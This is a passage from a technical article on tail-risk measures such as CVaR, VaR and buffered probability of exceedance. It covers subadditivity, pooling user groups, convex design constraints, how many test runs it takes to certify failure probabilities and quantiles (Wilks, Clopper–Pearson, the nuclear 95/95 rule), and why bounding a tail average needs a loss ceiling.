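For any two numbers, a₊ + b₊ is at least (a+b)₊, since a negative number can only reduce the sum inside the bracket. The right-hand side is therefore at least

(t₁+t₂) + E[(X + Y − (t₁+t₂))₊]/p.

This is the expression in the minimum formula for X + Y, evaluated at t = t₁ + t₂. CVaR(X + Y) is the minimum of that expression over t, so it cannot be larger than this value. The bound holds whether or not X and Y are independent.

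In the two-component example, t₁ = t₂ = 0, and the expression for the sum at t = 0 is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6. At t = 1 it falls to 1 + 0.0016/0.05 = 1.032. All the slack in the additive bound therefore comes from the last step.

Another proof in Embrechts and Wang shows the reason more directly. For n equally likely uses, the tail average is the mean of the m largest losses. In the m uses where the total X + Y is highest, the losses from X add up to at most the sum of the m largest losses from X. The same holds for Y, so the tail average of the total is at most the sum of the two tail averages. They are equal if X and Y have their m worst uses in common.

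For the hundred components, the additive bound on CVaR is 80. If the components are independent, the true value is about 8.5. If they always fail together, the true value is 100 × 0.04/0.05 = 80, so the bound is exact. A tester who has only separate results for each part cannot exclude that case, so no smaller bound would be safe. The same inequality also bounds the risk of a new version of a program by the risk of the old version plus the risk of the difference between them.

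### The union-bound rule for failure rates

VaR and POE also have a rule for addition, but it needs a different level for each part. Let x be the VaR of X at level 1−p₁ and y the VaR of Y at level 1−p₂. If X + Y is above x + y, then X is above x or Y is above y. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So P(X + Y > x + y) is at most p₁ + p₂, which means

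VaR₁₋₍ₚ₁₊ₚ₂₎(X + Y) ≤ VaR₁₋ₚ₁(X) + VaR₁₋ₚ₂(Y).

The probability that X + Y exceeds τ₁ + τ₂ is at most the probability that X exceeds τ₁ plus the probability that Y exceeds τ₂. Like subadditivity, this holds for any dependence between X and Y.

VaR bounds can therefore be combined if the tester divides the tail share among the parts. In the two-component example, two certificates at p = 0.05 correctly bound the sum's VaR at level 0.90 by 0. For a bound at level 0.95, the two tail shares must add up to 0.05. An equal split gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2, while giving 0.04 to one component and 0.01 to the other gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is the true value. The tester must choose the split before seeing the data, or use bounds that hold for all splits at once.

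With many parts, the shares become very small. For the hundred components and a total share of 0.05, the best split gives a bound of 99 on the VaR of the sum. Adding the CVaRs gives 80, which also bounds the VaR, and this calculation needs certificates only at p = 0.05.

The rule works better when any failure of a part counts as a failure of the whole. Kouri's example is a memory chip made of millions of identical cells, where a rare event in one cell may make the whole system fail. If a chip has a million cells and its failure probability must be at most 0.01, the union bound requires at most 10⁻⁸ per cell. If cells fail independently with that probability, the chip fails with probability 0.00995, so the requirement is hardly stricter than necessary. The union bound is loose mainly when parts tend to fail together, which is when adding CVaRs gives the tightest bound.

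Subadditivity gives a bound on the whole only if the loss of the whole is at most the sum of the losses of the parts. The union bound does not need this condition. Suppose a basement has a main pump and a backup. A repair to either costs 1, but if both fail, the basement floods and the damage is 1,000. Adding certificates on the repair costs does not bound the flood damage. A bound on the main pump's failure probability does bound the probability of a flood, because a flood cannot happen unless that pump fails.

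### Is VaR subadditive in practice?

Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications. They saw no reason to choose a more complicated measure for coherence alone. Their paper was the first version of the 2012 paper, which gives a theorem with explicit conditions.

The theorem requires both losses to have tails that fall off roughly as a power of the loss. More exactly, P(L > tx)/P(L > t) must approach x⁻ᵃ as t grows, where a is the tail index. The index must be the same for both losses and greater than 1, and the condition must hold for the two losses jointly. The largest joint losses also cannot all lie along one line, as they would if Y were always twice X. Under these conditions, VaR is subadditive for all small enough p. The losses may depend on each other, for example because both assets follow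 the same market.

If X and Y are independent Pareto losses, each exceeding x with probability x⁻ᵃ, then each has a VaR of p^(−1/a) at exceedance probability p, and the two VaRs add up to 2 × p^(−1/a). A very large total almost always comes from one very large loss, so P(X + Y > s) is close to 2s⁻ᵃ for large s. Setting this equal to p gives a VaR of about 2^(1/a) × p^(−1/a) for the sum. The factor 2^(1/a) is 1.26 for a = 3 and 1.88 for a = 1.1, so in both cases the VaR of the sum is less than the sum of the VaRs when p is small.

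For a = 0.5 the factor is 4, so the VaR of the sum is twice the sum of the VaRs. Daníelsson and colleagues note that the mean is infinite when a is below 1, so CVaR doesn't help in that case either. They think most financial assets have a finite mean, but put a at around 1 for non-life insurance, such as cover for storm damage.

The argument is reasonable for market losses at very small p, but it is much weaker support for a certificate, because a certificate has a fixed p and the theorem doesn't give a threshold for p below which subadditivity holds. If we replace the normal returns in the shock example with fat-tailed ones (a tenth of a Student-t variable with four degrees of freedom), the theorem's conditions hold, but at p = 0.01 the two VaRs add up to about 1.4 and the VaR of the pair is about 10. The theorem also doesn't cover losses with a ceiling M, including any harm score on a fixed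 scale, because their tail probability is exactly zero above M.

Daníelsson and colleagues also found that VaR estimates from small samples can violate subadditivity even where the true VaR is subadditive. Their simplest example is five throws of two dice, with low scores as the bad outcomes and p = 1/3. The second-lowest scores on the two dice are 3 and 4, which add up to 7, but the second-lowest total is 6. Such an estimate equals one of a few extreme observations, whose position is largely a matter of luck. Fitting a power law to the tail removed most of the violations in their simulations. But the fitted tail is an estimate that relies on the power law, so it doesn't give a distribution-free bound.

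The sample CVaR of a total is never above the sum of the sample CVaRs of its parts, because the argument with n equally likely uses applies to any list of joint test results.

### Pooling groups of users

Suppose each use comes from one of several groups, such as beginners and experts. The population's POE at τ is the average of the groups' POEs at τ, weighted by their shares of use. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if POE at τ is at most p in every group, it is at most p in the population. A bound of τ on VaR at level 1−p also carries over, because it is equivalent to a bound of p on POE at τ. Both bounds hold for any mix of groups, even if the mix is unknown or changes after the test.

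A bound that holds for the CVaR of each group need not hold for the CVaR of their mixture. For example, let p = 0.5, and suppose group A always has a loss of 1, while group B has a loss of 2 with probability 0.25 and a loss of 0 otherwise. Both groups have a CVaR of 1, but an equal mixture of them has a CVaR of 1.25.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| POE at 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
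| VaR at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| bPOE at 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In group B, the worst half consists of the losses of 2 and an equal share of zeros. In the mixture, losses of 1 from group A replace those zeros, so the average loss in the worst half is higher than in either group. bPOE at a threshold of 1 is also higher in the mixture, at 0.75, compared with 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

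Mafusalov and colleagues prove in general that the CVaR of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the groups' CVaRs. In the minimum formula, each group's CVaR uses the t that is best for that group, but the mixture has to use one t for all groups. Their proof also suggests bounding every group at the same t. For a fixed t, the value of t + E[(L−t)₊]/p for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the groups. If the expression is at most c in every group for the same t, the CVaR of any mixture is at most c. At t = 1, the expression is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so CVaR is at most 1.5 for every mixture. For the equal mixture, the expression is the average, 1.25.

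If losses are never negative, a tester who has only the groups' CVaR bounds can still bound the population's CVaR by twice the largest of them. Suppose CVaR is at most c in every group. As in the derivation of the bound pc/s, the losses above c contribute at most pc to each group's expected loss, so E[(L−c)₊] is at most pc in every group and in the population. Putting t = c into the minimum formula gives a CVaR of at most c + pc/p = 2c for the population.

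The factor of two is nearly exact for small p. Let p = 0.05, and suppose 5% of users always have a loss of 1, while the others have a loss of 1,000,000 with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸ and otherwise 0. Both groups have a CVaR of 1, but the population has a CVaR of 1.95.

A bound on the whole population gives only a weak bound on a small group. If the overall failure rate is at most 0.01, a group with a share w of all uses can still fail at a rate of up to 0.01/w. For a group with 1% of uses, this limit is 1, so every use in the group could fail. Similarly, if losses are non-negative and the population's CVaR is at most c, the inequality for mixtures implies that the group's CVaR is at most c/w. Protecting every group therefore requires a certificate for each one.

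### Where buffered probability fits

bPOE is not a coherent risk measure. It is a share of outcomes and cannot exceed 1, so it cannot double whenever the losses double. It is not subadditive at a fixed threshold either. Two constant losses of 12 each have a bPOE of 0 at τ = 20, while their sum, 24, has a bPOE of 1.

It does inherit two useful properties from CVaR. One is monotonicity. The other is quasi-convexity, which means that a blend of two losses never has a higher bPOE than the worse of the two. For a weight λ between 0 and 1,

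bPOE of λX + (1−λ)Y ≤ the larger of bPOE(X) and bPOE(Y),

all at the same threshold τ. To see why, let p be the larger of the two. Then X and Y both have a CVaR of at most τ at level 1−p. By homogeneity and subadditivity, so does the blend, and its bPOE is therefore at most p. A blend in this sense averages the two losses within each use. It differs from a mixture of user groups, under which *Buffered probability of exceedance* proves bPOE to be concave, so that pooling can raise it.

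POE is not quasi-convex. In the two-component example, each component exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.04, but their average exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.0784. At the same threshold, bPOE is 0.1 for each component and for their average.

The same reasoning shows that the bPOE of X + Y at τ₁ + τ₂ is at most the larger of the bPOE of X at τ₁ and the bPOE of Y at τ₂. The union bound on the POE of X + Y is the sum of the two POEs at those thresholds. *Minimizing Buffered Probability of Exceedance by Progressive Hedging* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2019) reports that 4% of hurricanes that reach land in the United States do more than $50 billion of damage, and that the worst 10% average about $50 billion. Suppose a total loss has k parts, each with these figures. The union bound limits the probability that the total exceeds k × $50 billion to 0.04k, and the bPOE rule limits it to 0.1. The bPOE rule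 gives the lower limit when there are three or more parts, and in general when the number of parts exceeds the ratio of each part's bPOE to its POE.

Kouri credits Mafusalov and Uryasev with proving that bPOE is the minimal upper bound on POE among functions that are monotone, quasi-convex and closed. A function is closed if, whenever its value is at most p for every loss in a convergent sequence, its value is also at most p for the limit. A designer therefore cannot get a tighter bound than bPOE that keeps all three properties.

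Suppose a loss is 60 in one of ten equally likely uses and zero in the other nine, and let τ = 19. Its POE is 0.1. Moving the 60 to a second use, and then to a third, gives two more losses with the same distribution. The average of the three losses is 20 in each of those three uses, so its POE is 0.3. A quasi-convex bound on POE that depends only on the loss distribution must be at least 0.3 for the average, and therefore at least 0.3 for the original loss. The original loss has a bPOE of 6/19, or about 0.32. Much of the gap between POE and bPOE therefore comes from requiring quasi-convexity, and no other bound of this kind can remove that part.

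### A convex substitute for a limit on the failure rate

Quasi-convexity matters when a computer searches for a good design. Suppose an engineer wants the cheapest design x for which the loss L(x) exceeds τ with probability at most p. With a finite list of scenarios, POE moves in jumps as x changes, so its slope doesn't show how to change x to reduce it. An unacceptable design can also lie between two acceptable ones. Mafusalov and colleagues note that such problems usually need a yes-or-no variable for each of many scenarios. Daníelsson and colleagues note that a VaR limit makes portfolio choice NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

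A CVaR limit removes these difficulties if the loss in each scenario is a convex function of x. Any blend of two acceptable designs is then acceptable, and with a convex cost, a design that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Minimising bPOE takes one more step, because its formula multiplies a by the loss:

min over x and a ≥ 0 of E[(a(L(x)−τ) + 1)₊].

If L(x) = b·x, where the coefficients b vary between scenarios, the bracket is b·(ax) − aτ + 1, which is linear in ax and a. The engineer can therefore treat ax as a new variable, solve a convex problem, and divide by a to recover x. Rockafellar and Uryasev use the convexity to apply progressive hedging, a method that repeatedly solves each scenario separately and moves the solutions toward agreement.

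Kouri describes CVaR limits as the best convex approximation of limits on a failure probability. The result comes from Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), who studied replacing the step function inside POE with any convex function φ that is nonnegative, nondecreasing and at least 1 at zero. Then φ(L−τ) is at least 1 whenever L exceeds τ, so E[φ(L−τ)] is an upper bound on POE. If this bound is at most p, the design meets the original limit.

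The best φ is the ramp in the bPOE formula, (ay + 1)₊. A convex function never falls below its tangent at zero, so φ(y) is at least 1 + ay for some slope a ≥ 0. Since φ is also never negative, it is at least (ay + 1)₊, and the ramp with that slope gives a bound at least as low. The best slope gives bPOE itself. For a standard normal loss and τ = 2, POE is 0.023 and bPOE is 0.058. The best bound from an exponential φ, known as the Chernoff bound, is 0.135.

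The ramp's kink is a practical drawback. Kouri considers designs where each evaluation of the loss requires solving differential equations, and methods for functions with kinks often need too many evaluations. Squaring the ramp gives a smooth φ and raises the bound in the normal example to 0.074. He applies his smooth version to the design of a three-dimensional elastic beam under random loads.

The substitute is best only among bounds of this form, and it may rule out many designs that meet the original limit. Only the search for a design requires convexity, so an engineer who just needs a low failure rate can use CVaR to find a design and then certify that design's POE on fresh test data.

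## How many test cases does it take to certify a failure probability or a quantile?

A tester can certify a design's POE at a threshold τ by counting failures, the runs whose loss is above τ. If the runs are independent and come from one distribution, the number of failures in n runs is binomial, whatever that distribution is. The same count gives a certificate for VaR. Unlike a certificate for a tail average, neither certificate needs a loss ceiling or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

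### Runs without a failure

Let q be the true POE at τ. All n runs succeed with probability (1−q)ⁿ. Suppose the tester reports "POE is at most p" if no run fails, and makes no claim otherwise. The report is false only if q is above p and every run happens to succeed. That has probability (1−q)ⁿ, which is then less than (1−p)ⁿ. So n runs without failure certify POE ≤ p with confidence 1−δ when

(1−p)ⁿ ≤ δ.

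For p = 0.01, the left-hand side is 0.05004 after 298 runs and 0.04954 after 299, so 95% confidence takes 299 runs.

| Certified POE | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

For small p, the number of runs needed at 95% confidence is close to 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Certifying a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

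Without assumptions about the losses, no method can certify the same bound with fewer runs. Suppose one system never fails, and a second behaves identically except that it fails with probability just above 0.01. In 298 runs, the second system has slightly more than a 5% chance of no failures, and its record is then indistinguishable from the first system's. A method that always certifies the first system at p = 0.01 will therefore wrongly certify the second more often than the allowed 5%.

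A cruder analysis can need far more runs. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the exact binomial calculation with a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. At 95% confidence, the simpler formula needs 15,178 runs for p = 0.01 and about 1.5 million for p = 0.001. The number of runs grows as 1/p² instead of 1/p because the formula uses the same margin for rare and common failures, although the observed rate of a rare failure varies much less between campaigns.

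### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the rule to test campaigns with failures. If k of n runs fail, the bound U is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) Uʲ (1−U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. If every run fails, U is 1. For k = 0 the equation is (1−U)ⁿ = δ, the zero-failure rule again.

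The bound U is wrong when it falls below the true failure probability q. U rises with the number of failures, so this happens only when the count is at most k*, the highest count for which U is below q. If the failure probability were U(k*), a count of k* or fewer would have probability exactly δ. Such a count is less likely under q, which is larger, so the bound is wrong with probability less than δ.

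*Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) uses 21 measurements of caesium-137 on waste objects to estimate what share of all the objects exceeds 100 becquerels per square centimetre. The highest measurement is 156.67 and the second highest is 79.67, so one object in the sample is above the threshold. If the true share were U = 0.207, the probability of finding no objects above the threshold in a sample of 21 would be 0.793²¹ = 0.008, and the probability of finding exactly one would be 21 × 0.207 × 0.793²⁰ = 0.042. These add up to 0.05, so with 95% confidence at most 20.7% of all the objects exceed the threshold, compared with 4.8% of the sample.

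Blatman and colleagues instead use inequalities based on the mean and variance, and get bounds between 23.3% and 44.8% for the same threshold and confidence. The lowest assumes that the tail of the density is convex. Counting gives a tighter bound here without that assumption. At a threshold of 156.67, which no measurement exceeds, counting gives 13.3% and the convexity assumption gives 7.1%, so an assumption about shape can tighten the bound far out in the tail. However, the confidence level of the 7.1% bound is only approximate. In their simulations with samples of ten, the convexity-based bound was too low 10% of the time.

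### The largest loss as a bound on a quantile

Sometimes the tester has no set threshold and wants to know what loss the system exceeds in only 1% of uses. Let V be VaR at level 1−p. The largest of n losses is below V only if all n are. By the definition of VaR, a single loss is below V with probability at most 1−p, so all n are below V with probability at most (1−p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299 this is less than 0.05, so the largest of 299 losses is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The argument holds whether or not the loss distribution has atoms. The statistician S. S. Wilks published the method in 1941.

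The number of runs is the same as in the zero-failure rule because limits on VaR and POE are equivalent, and the largest loss is at or below τ exactly when no run has failed. Santra, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* to turn a quantile bound into a limit on the probability that a planned movement, such as a car's lane change, violates a constraint. They take the quantile bound from a confidence band, which covers all quantile levels at once and needs more than 18,000 runs at p = 0.01 even for a single constraint.

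Wilks's bound, unlike the zero-failure rule, lets the tester set the threshold at the largest observed loss. If the largest of 299 losses is 19, the tester can state with 95% confidence that POE at 19 is at most 0.01, because the derivation accounts for choosing the threshold this way.

Lower-ranked losses also work if there are enough runs. The (k+1)th largest loss is below V only if at most k losses are at V or above. It is therefore a valid bound when

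Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ,

which is the Clopper–Pearson condition with p in place of U. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, give an equivalent formula. For the waste objects, the second-highest measurement, 79.67, is a bound on the quantile at level 0.793, which leaves the same 20.7% above it. Blatman and colleagues call it a major drawback that Wilks's formula can only be applied at measured values, and they give no Wilks figure for 100. Clopper–Pearson fills that gap, since it works at any threshold that the tester fixes in advance.

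*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* credits Robbins with a proof that only order statistics, meaning the sorted observations, can give quantile limits that hold for every distribution. Ranks are whole numbers, so, as *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out, the actual confidence is often higher than the tester asked for, and the limits are then more extreme than necessary. A tester with 400 runs has to use the largest loss to bound the 99th percentile, because the second largest becomes valid only at 473 runs. The confidence rises to 98%, but the largest of 400 losses tends to be higher than the largest of 299. A bound on POE makes better use of the extra runs, falling from 0.010 to 0.0075 if none of the 400 fail.

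Research on conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs, often uses a weaker guarantee that needs only 99 runs. The next loss is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 losses, so it exceeds the largest of the first 99 with probability at most 0.01. But this probability is an average over the test data as well as the next use. If the loss is continuous, the largest of 99 losses is below the true 99th percentile in 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, of test campaigns. Long and colleagues distinguish this "marginal" guarantee from the two-level kind, which is the kind a certificate needs in the sense used here.

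### The 95/95 rule in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers use Wilks's bound to show that a reactor would survive a loss of coolant. US rules say that the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal cladding must not exceed 2200°F, about 1200°C. A regulatory guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires analysts who use realistic models to account for uncertainty so that there is a high probability of staying within the limits. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* reports that NRC Regulatory Guide 1.157 proposes 95% as high enough. Kloos and Pointner (2016), in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, describe a similar criterion, with a limit of 1200°C, a probability of at least 95% and a stated statistical confidence. Setting the confidence to 95% as well gives the 95/95 rule, which takes 59 runs.

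In each run, the analyst draws a value for each uncertain input, such as the reactor's power or the fuel's thermal conductivity, and a computer program simulates the accident and calculates the peak temperature. After 59 runs, the analyst compares the highest temperature with the limit. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs. Blatman and colleagues say that GRS, the German nuclear safety institute, introduced the formula to the field in the early 1990s, and Zhang, Szilard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparisons of Wilks' and Monte Carlo Methods*, call the method the de facto industry standard. The 5% in this rule is a share of simulated accidents. An error in the program or in the input distributions would undermine the result, and adding runs would not reveal it.

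A second limit applies to how much of the cladding oxidises. If the analyst wants upper bounds on temperature and oxidation that hold jointly, the number of runs required rises to 93, because each of the two maxima can leave out a separate part of the distribution. This is the same number needed to use the second-largest value of a single output as its bound. When the limits are fixed, Pál and Makai recommend instead counting a run as a success only if it meets both. Each run then gives a single yes-or-no result, so 59 runs without failure are again enough.

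Pál and Makai also criticise the 95/95 method. They drew 1,000 samples of 58 values from a lognormal distribution whose true 95th percentile was 27.73. The largest value in a sample ranged from 22.62 to 132.27, and it exceeded the true percentile in 949 samples, almost exactly as the theory predicts. They were worried because 224 samples had a higher maximum than the first sample, whose maximum was 45, and they concluded that the method needs a larger safety margin. However, the method is not meant to bound the maximum of a future sample. Their experiment confirms the method's actual guarantee and shows how widely the reported figure can vary by chance.

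*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes an imaginary device with 2,500 possible states, of which about one in 100 clearly violates the safety limit. An analyst who draws 59 states will miss all of the violations about 55% of the time and declare that the device meets the 95/95 standard. The declaration is correct, because the standard allows violations in up to 5% of states. If violations in 1% of states are unacceptable, the remedy is to choose a smaller p, the allowed probability of a violation. With 459 draws, the chance of missing them all is about 1%.

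Many analysts now have the computing power for more runs. *Rank statistics and bootstrap* traces the small run counts to the 1990s, when computers were too slow for more, and proposes hundreds of runs to locate the 95th percentile more precisely.

### How often a good system fails the test

The confidence level limits the chance that an unsafe system passes, but not the chance that a safe one fails. In the running example, the true POE at τ = 20 is 0.005, half of the 0.01 that 299 runs can certify. All 299 runs succeed with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, so a system twice as safe as required fails the test 78% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the system would need a failure probability of 0.00017, about one fifty-eighth of the certified limit.

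A good system is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures than a shorter one that allows none. Every test in the table below certifies POE ≤ 0.01 with 95% confidence. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) lists the first five run counts, which are for the largest to the fifth-largest value.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if POE is 0.005 | POE at which a system passes 95% of the time |
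|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 0.00017 |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 0.00075 |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 0.0013 |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 0.0018 |
| 913 | 4 | 52% | 0.0022 |
| about 1,940 | 12 | 82% | 0.0040 |
| about 3,140 | 22 | 95% | 0.0050 |

In 299 runs, a system with a POE of 0.005 fails 1.5 times on average and one at the limit of 0.01 fails about three times, a difference too small to tell them apart reliably. In 3,140 runs, the averages are about 16 and 31, and the typical variation around them is only four to six failures. The longer test needs about ten times as many runs and benefits the developer, but it gives the user no more protection against a system with a POE just above 0.01. When runs are expensive, the developer may find it cheaper to make the system much safer than required and take the short test.

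The tester must choose the row before the test begins. Suppose a team plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 runs because that test allows one failure. For a system whose POE is just above 0.01, the chance of no failures in the first 299 runs is about 5.0%. The chance of one failure in those runs and none in the next 174 is about 2.6%. The team would therefore wrongly certify the system about 7.6% of the time, so its real confidence is about 92%. If the team keeps extending the test after each further failure, the confidence falls further.

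A team that has fixed n but no pass mark can report the Clopper–Pearson bound for the number of failures it observes. One failure in 299 runs gives a bound of 0.0158, which is a valid certificate but doesn't meet a limit of 0.01.

### Errors in level and errors in value

A small error in the probability level of a quantile certificate can mean a large error in loss. The bound may lie at a level ε above the one requested, for example at the true 99.7th percentile when the tester asked for the 99th. The quantile function is the inverse of the distribution function, so its slope is 1/f, where f is the density of the loss at that point. As Long and colleagues explain, a margin of ε in level therefore becomes a margin of roughly ε/f in value, which is larger where losses are sparser.

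The quantile level of the largest of 299 losses has the same distribution for any continuous loss. It is above 0.9977 in half of all test campaigns and above 0.9998 in 5% of them. The losses at these levels are very different.

| Loss distribution | True 99th percentile | Bound exceeds this in half of campaigns | Bound exceeds this in 5% of campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 99 | 99.8 | 99.98 |
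| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10 | 21 | 76 |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 66 | 249 | 2,650 |

With a Pareto loss and a = 1.1, the typical bound is almost four times the true percentile, and one campaign in twenty gives a bound at least forty times too high. All of these bounds are valid, but they are not much use as estimates of the quantile.

Taking a lower-ranked value from a larger number of runs reduces how far the bound overshoots the true percentile on average. For a normal loss, the true 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Hallee and Metzroth report that the largest of 299 values averages 2.87 and the fifth largest of 913 averages 2.58. For their own reactor calculations at the 95/95 level, they recommend the fourth largest of 153 runs over the largest of 59. This reduces the average overshoot from 41% to 21% of the true percentile's distance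 from the mean.

The running example has no losses between 20 and 100. Its true VaR at level 0.99 is 20, but the quantile bound, which is the largest of 299 losses, is 100 in 78% of campaigns. The system fails the POE test at τ = 20 in these same campaigns. If the worst loss were 3,780, the quantile bound would be 3,780 equally often, although neither the true VaR nor the POE certificate would change. A tester who already has a threshold is therefore better off certifying POE, because its error is only in the probability level.

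Long and colleagues also consider adding a margin in loss units to the sample quantile. They derive it from distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against every distribution close to the observed data. In simulations with 1,000 draws and p = 0.1, they tuned this margin separately for each of five distributions, and the average bound was 3% to 10% above the true quantile. The Hoeffding-based bound was 4% to 22% above it, with the largest excess for the exponential loss. But to certify a margin with their formula, a tester has to know that the losses lie in a bounded range and that the density there is at least some known value m, because the margin is proportional to 1/m. The tuned margins don't rest on this knowledge, so they can help estimate the quantile but can't certify a bound on it.

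## What more is needed to certify a tail average or a buffered probability?

Certifying CVaR or bPOE requires an assumption about the largest losses, because an outcome too rare to appear in the test data can raise a tail average by any amount.

### Why test data alone are not enough

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent cases on a system whose losses are never negative. A second system behaves identically, except that one use in a million has a loss of 10 million. The chance that the 1,000 cases include such a use is about 0.1%, so the two systems nearly always give the tester the same data. But these rare losses contribute 10⁻⁶ × 10⁷ = 10 to the second system's expected loss, so its CVaR at p = 0.05 is at least 10/0.05 = 200. If the rare loss were 10 billion, CVaR would be at least 200,000, and the tester would still have only a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

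By a similar argument, any CVaR certificate U that is valid for every loss distribution with a finite mean must be infinite with probability at least 1−δ. Let B be any number, and change the system so that it has a loss of pB/η with a small probability η. Its CVaR is then at least B, so U must be at least B with probability at least 1−δ when the changed system is tested. A campaign of n runs includes the new loss with probability at most nη, so on the original system U is at least B with probability at least 1−δ−nη. Letting η go to zero and then B go to infinity gives the result.

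Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the corresponding result for the mean. Romano and Wolf (2000) summarise it as saying that no method can give a bounded confidence interval for the mean without some restriction on the distributions. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists three conditions for the result: every distribution in the family has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. Harm scores that start at zero break the second condition, but Chen also shows that, without further restrictions, non-negative variables have no useful upper confidence bound on their mean. The same is true for CVaR, because CVaR is never below the mean and so any upper bound on it is also an upper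 bound on the mean.

Romano and Wolf respond by assuming that all values lie in a known range. An upper bound on CVaR requires only the top of that range, a loss ceiling M. The tester must set M from knowledge of the system or the scoring scale, because losses too rare to appear in the sample could exceed the largest one observed.

### A certificate from a confidence band

Given a ceiling, a tester can build a certificate from a confidence band, which bounds the whole distribution function of the loss at once. Let F(x) be the true probability that the loss is at most x, and Fₙ(x) the share of the n test losses that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the chance that the sample looks too good by more than ε at any point:

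P(Fₙ(x) − F(x) > ε for some x) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

provided the right-hand side is at most 1/2. Setting it equal to δ gives the width of the band,

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For ε = 0.01, this takes 14,979 runs at 95% confidence or 23,026 at 99%.

If the band holds, F(x) is at least Fₙ(x) − ε for every x, so each true quantile is at most the sample quantile at a level ε higher. With ε = 0.01, the true 98th percentile is at most the sample's 99th percentile. The sample gives no such bound for the top share ε of the distribution, because it has no quantile above 100%. Losses in that share may be missing from the data, so the tester counts them all as M.

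CVaR is the average of the quantiles over the worst share p. Of that share, ε now counts at M and the remaining p−ε takes the worst values in the sample. With confidence 1−δ,

CVaR₁₋ₚ ≤ [(p−ε) × C + εM] / p,

where C is the sample CVaR at level 1−p+ε, the average over the worst share p−ε of the sample. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, derive the bound in this form. It requires ε ≤ p. With fewer runs the only available bound is M itself, so at 95% confidence the first 599 runs achieve nothing for p = 0.05, and the first 14,978 achieve nothing for p = 0.01.

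The running example has a loss of 100 in 0.5% of uses, 20 in 1.5% and 10 in 8%, and its true CVaR at p = 0.05 is 22. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the sample matches the population exactly. The worst 4% of the sample contributes 0.005 × 100 + 0.015 × 20 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.0. If the tester knows that no loss exceeds 100, the bound on CVaR is (1.0 + 0.01 × 100)/0.05 = 40. With the same system and data, a tester who can only exclude losses above 1,000 gets a bound of (1.0 + 0.01 × 1,000)/0.05 = 220, ten times the true value.

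| Runs, at 95% confidence | ε | Bound at M = 100 | Bound at M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 90 | 787 |
| 14,979 | 0.010 | 40 | 220 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 29 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 24 | 46 |

The certified bound exceeds the true value by roughly ε(M − VaR)/p. Halving this excess takes four times as many runs, so a tester who can prove a ceiling M half as high needs about a quarter as many runs for the same excess.

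### Tighter bounds from the same data

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, gave an upper bound that needs a ceiling on the loss but no floor, and that covers losses with atoms. They compared it with Brown's 2007 bound, which needs a continuous loss with both a ceiling and a floor. Their bound was tighter in most, but not all, of their experiments. As the tail share p shrinks, its margin grows as 1/p, while Brown's grows only as 1/√p.

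The published paper also claimed that the new upper bound did not depend on the ceiling, which the impossibility argument rules out. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this after a reader, Joe Vincent, pointed it out. The bound depends on the ceiling but not on the floor.

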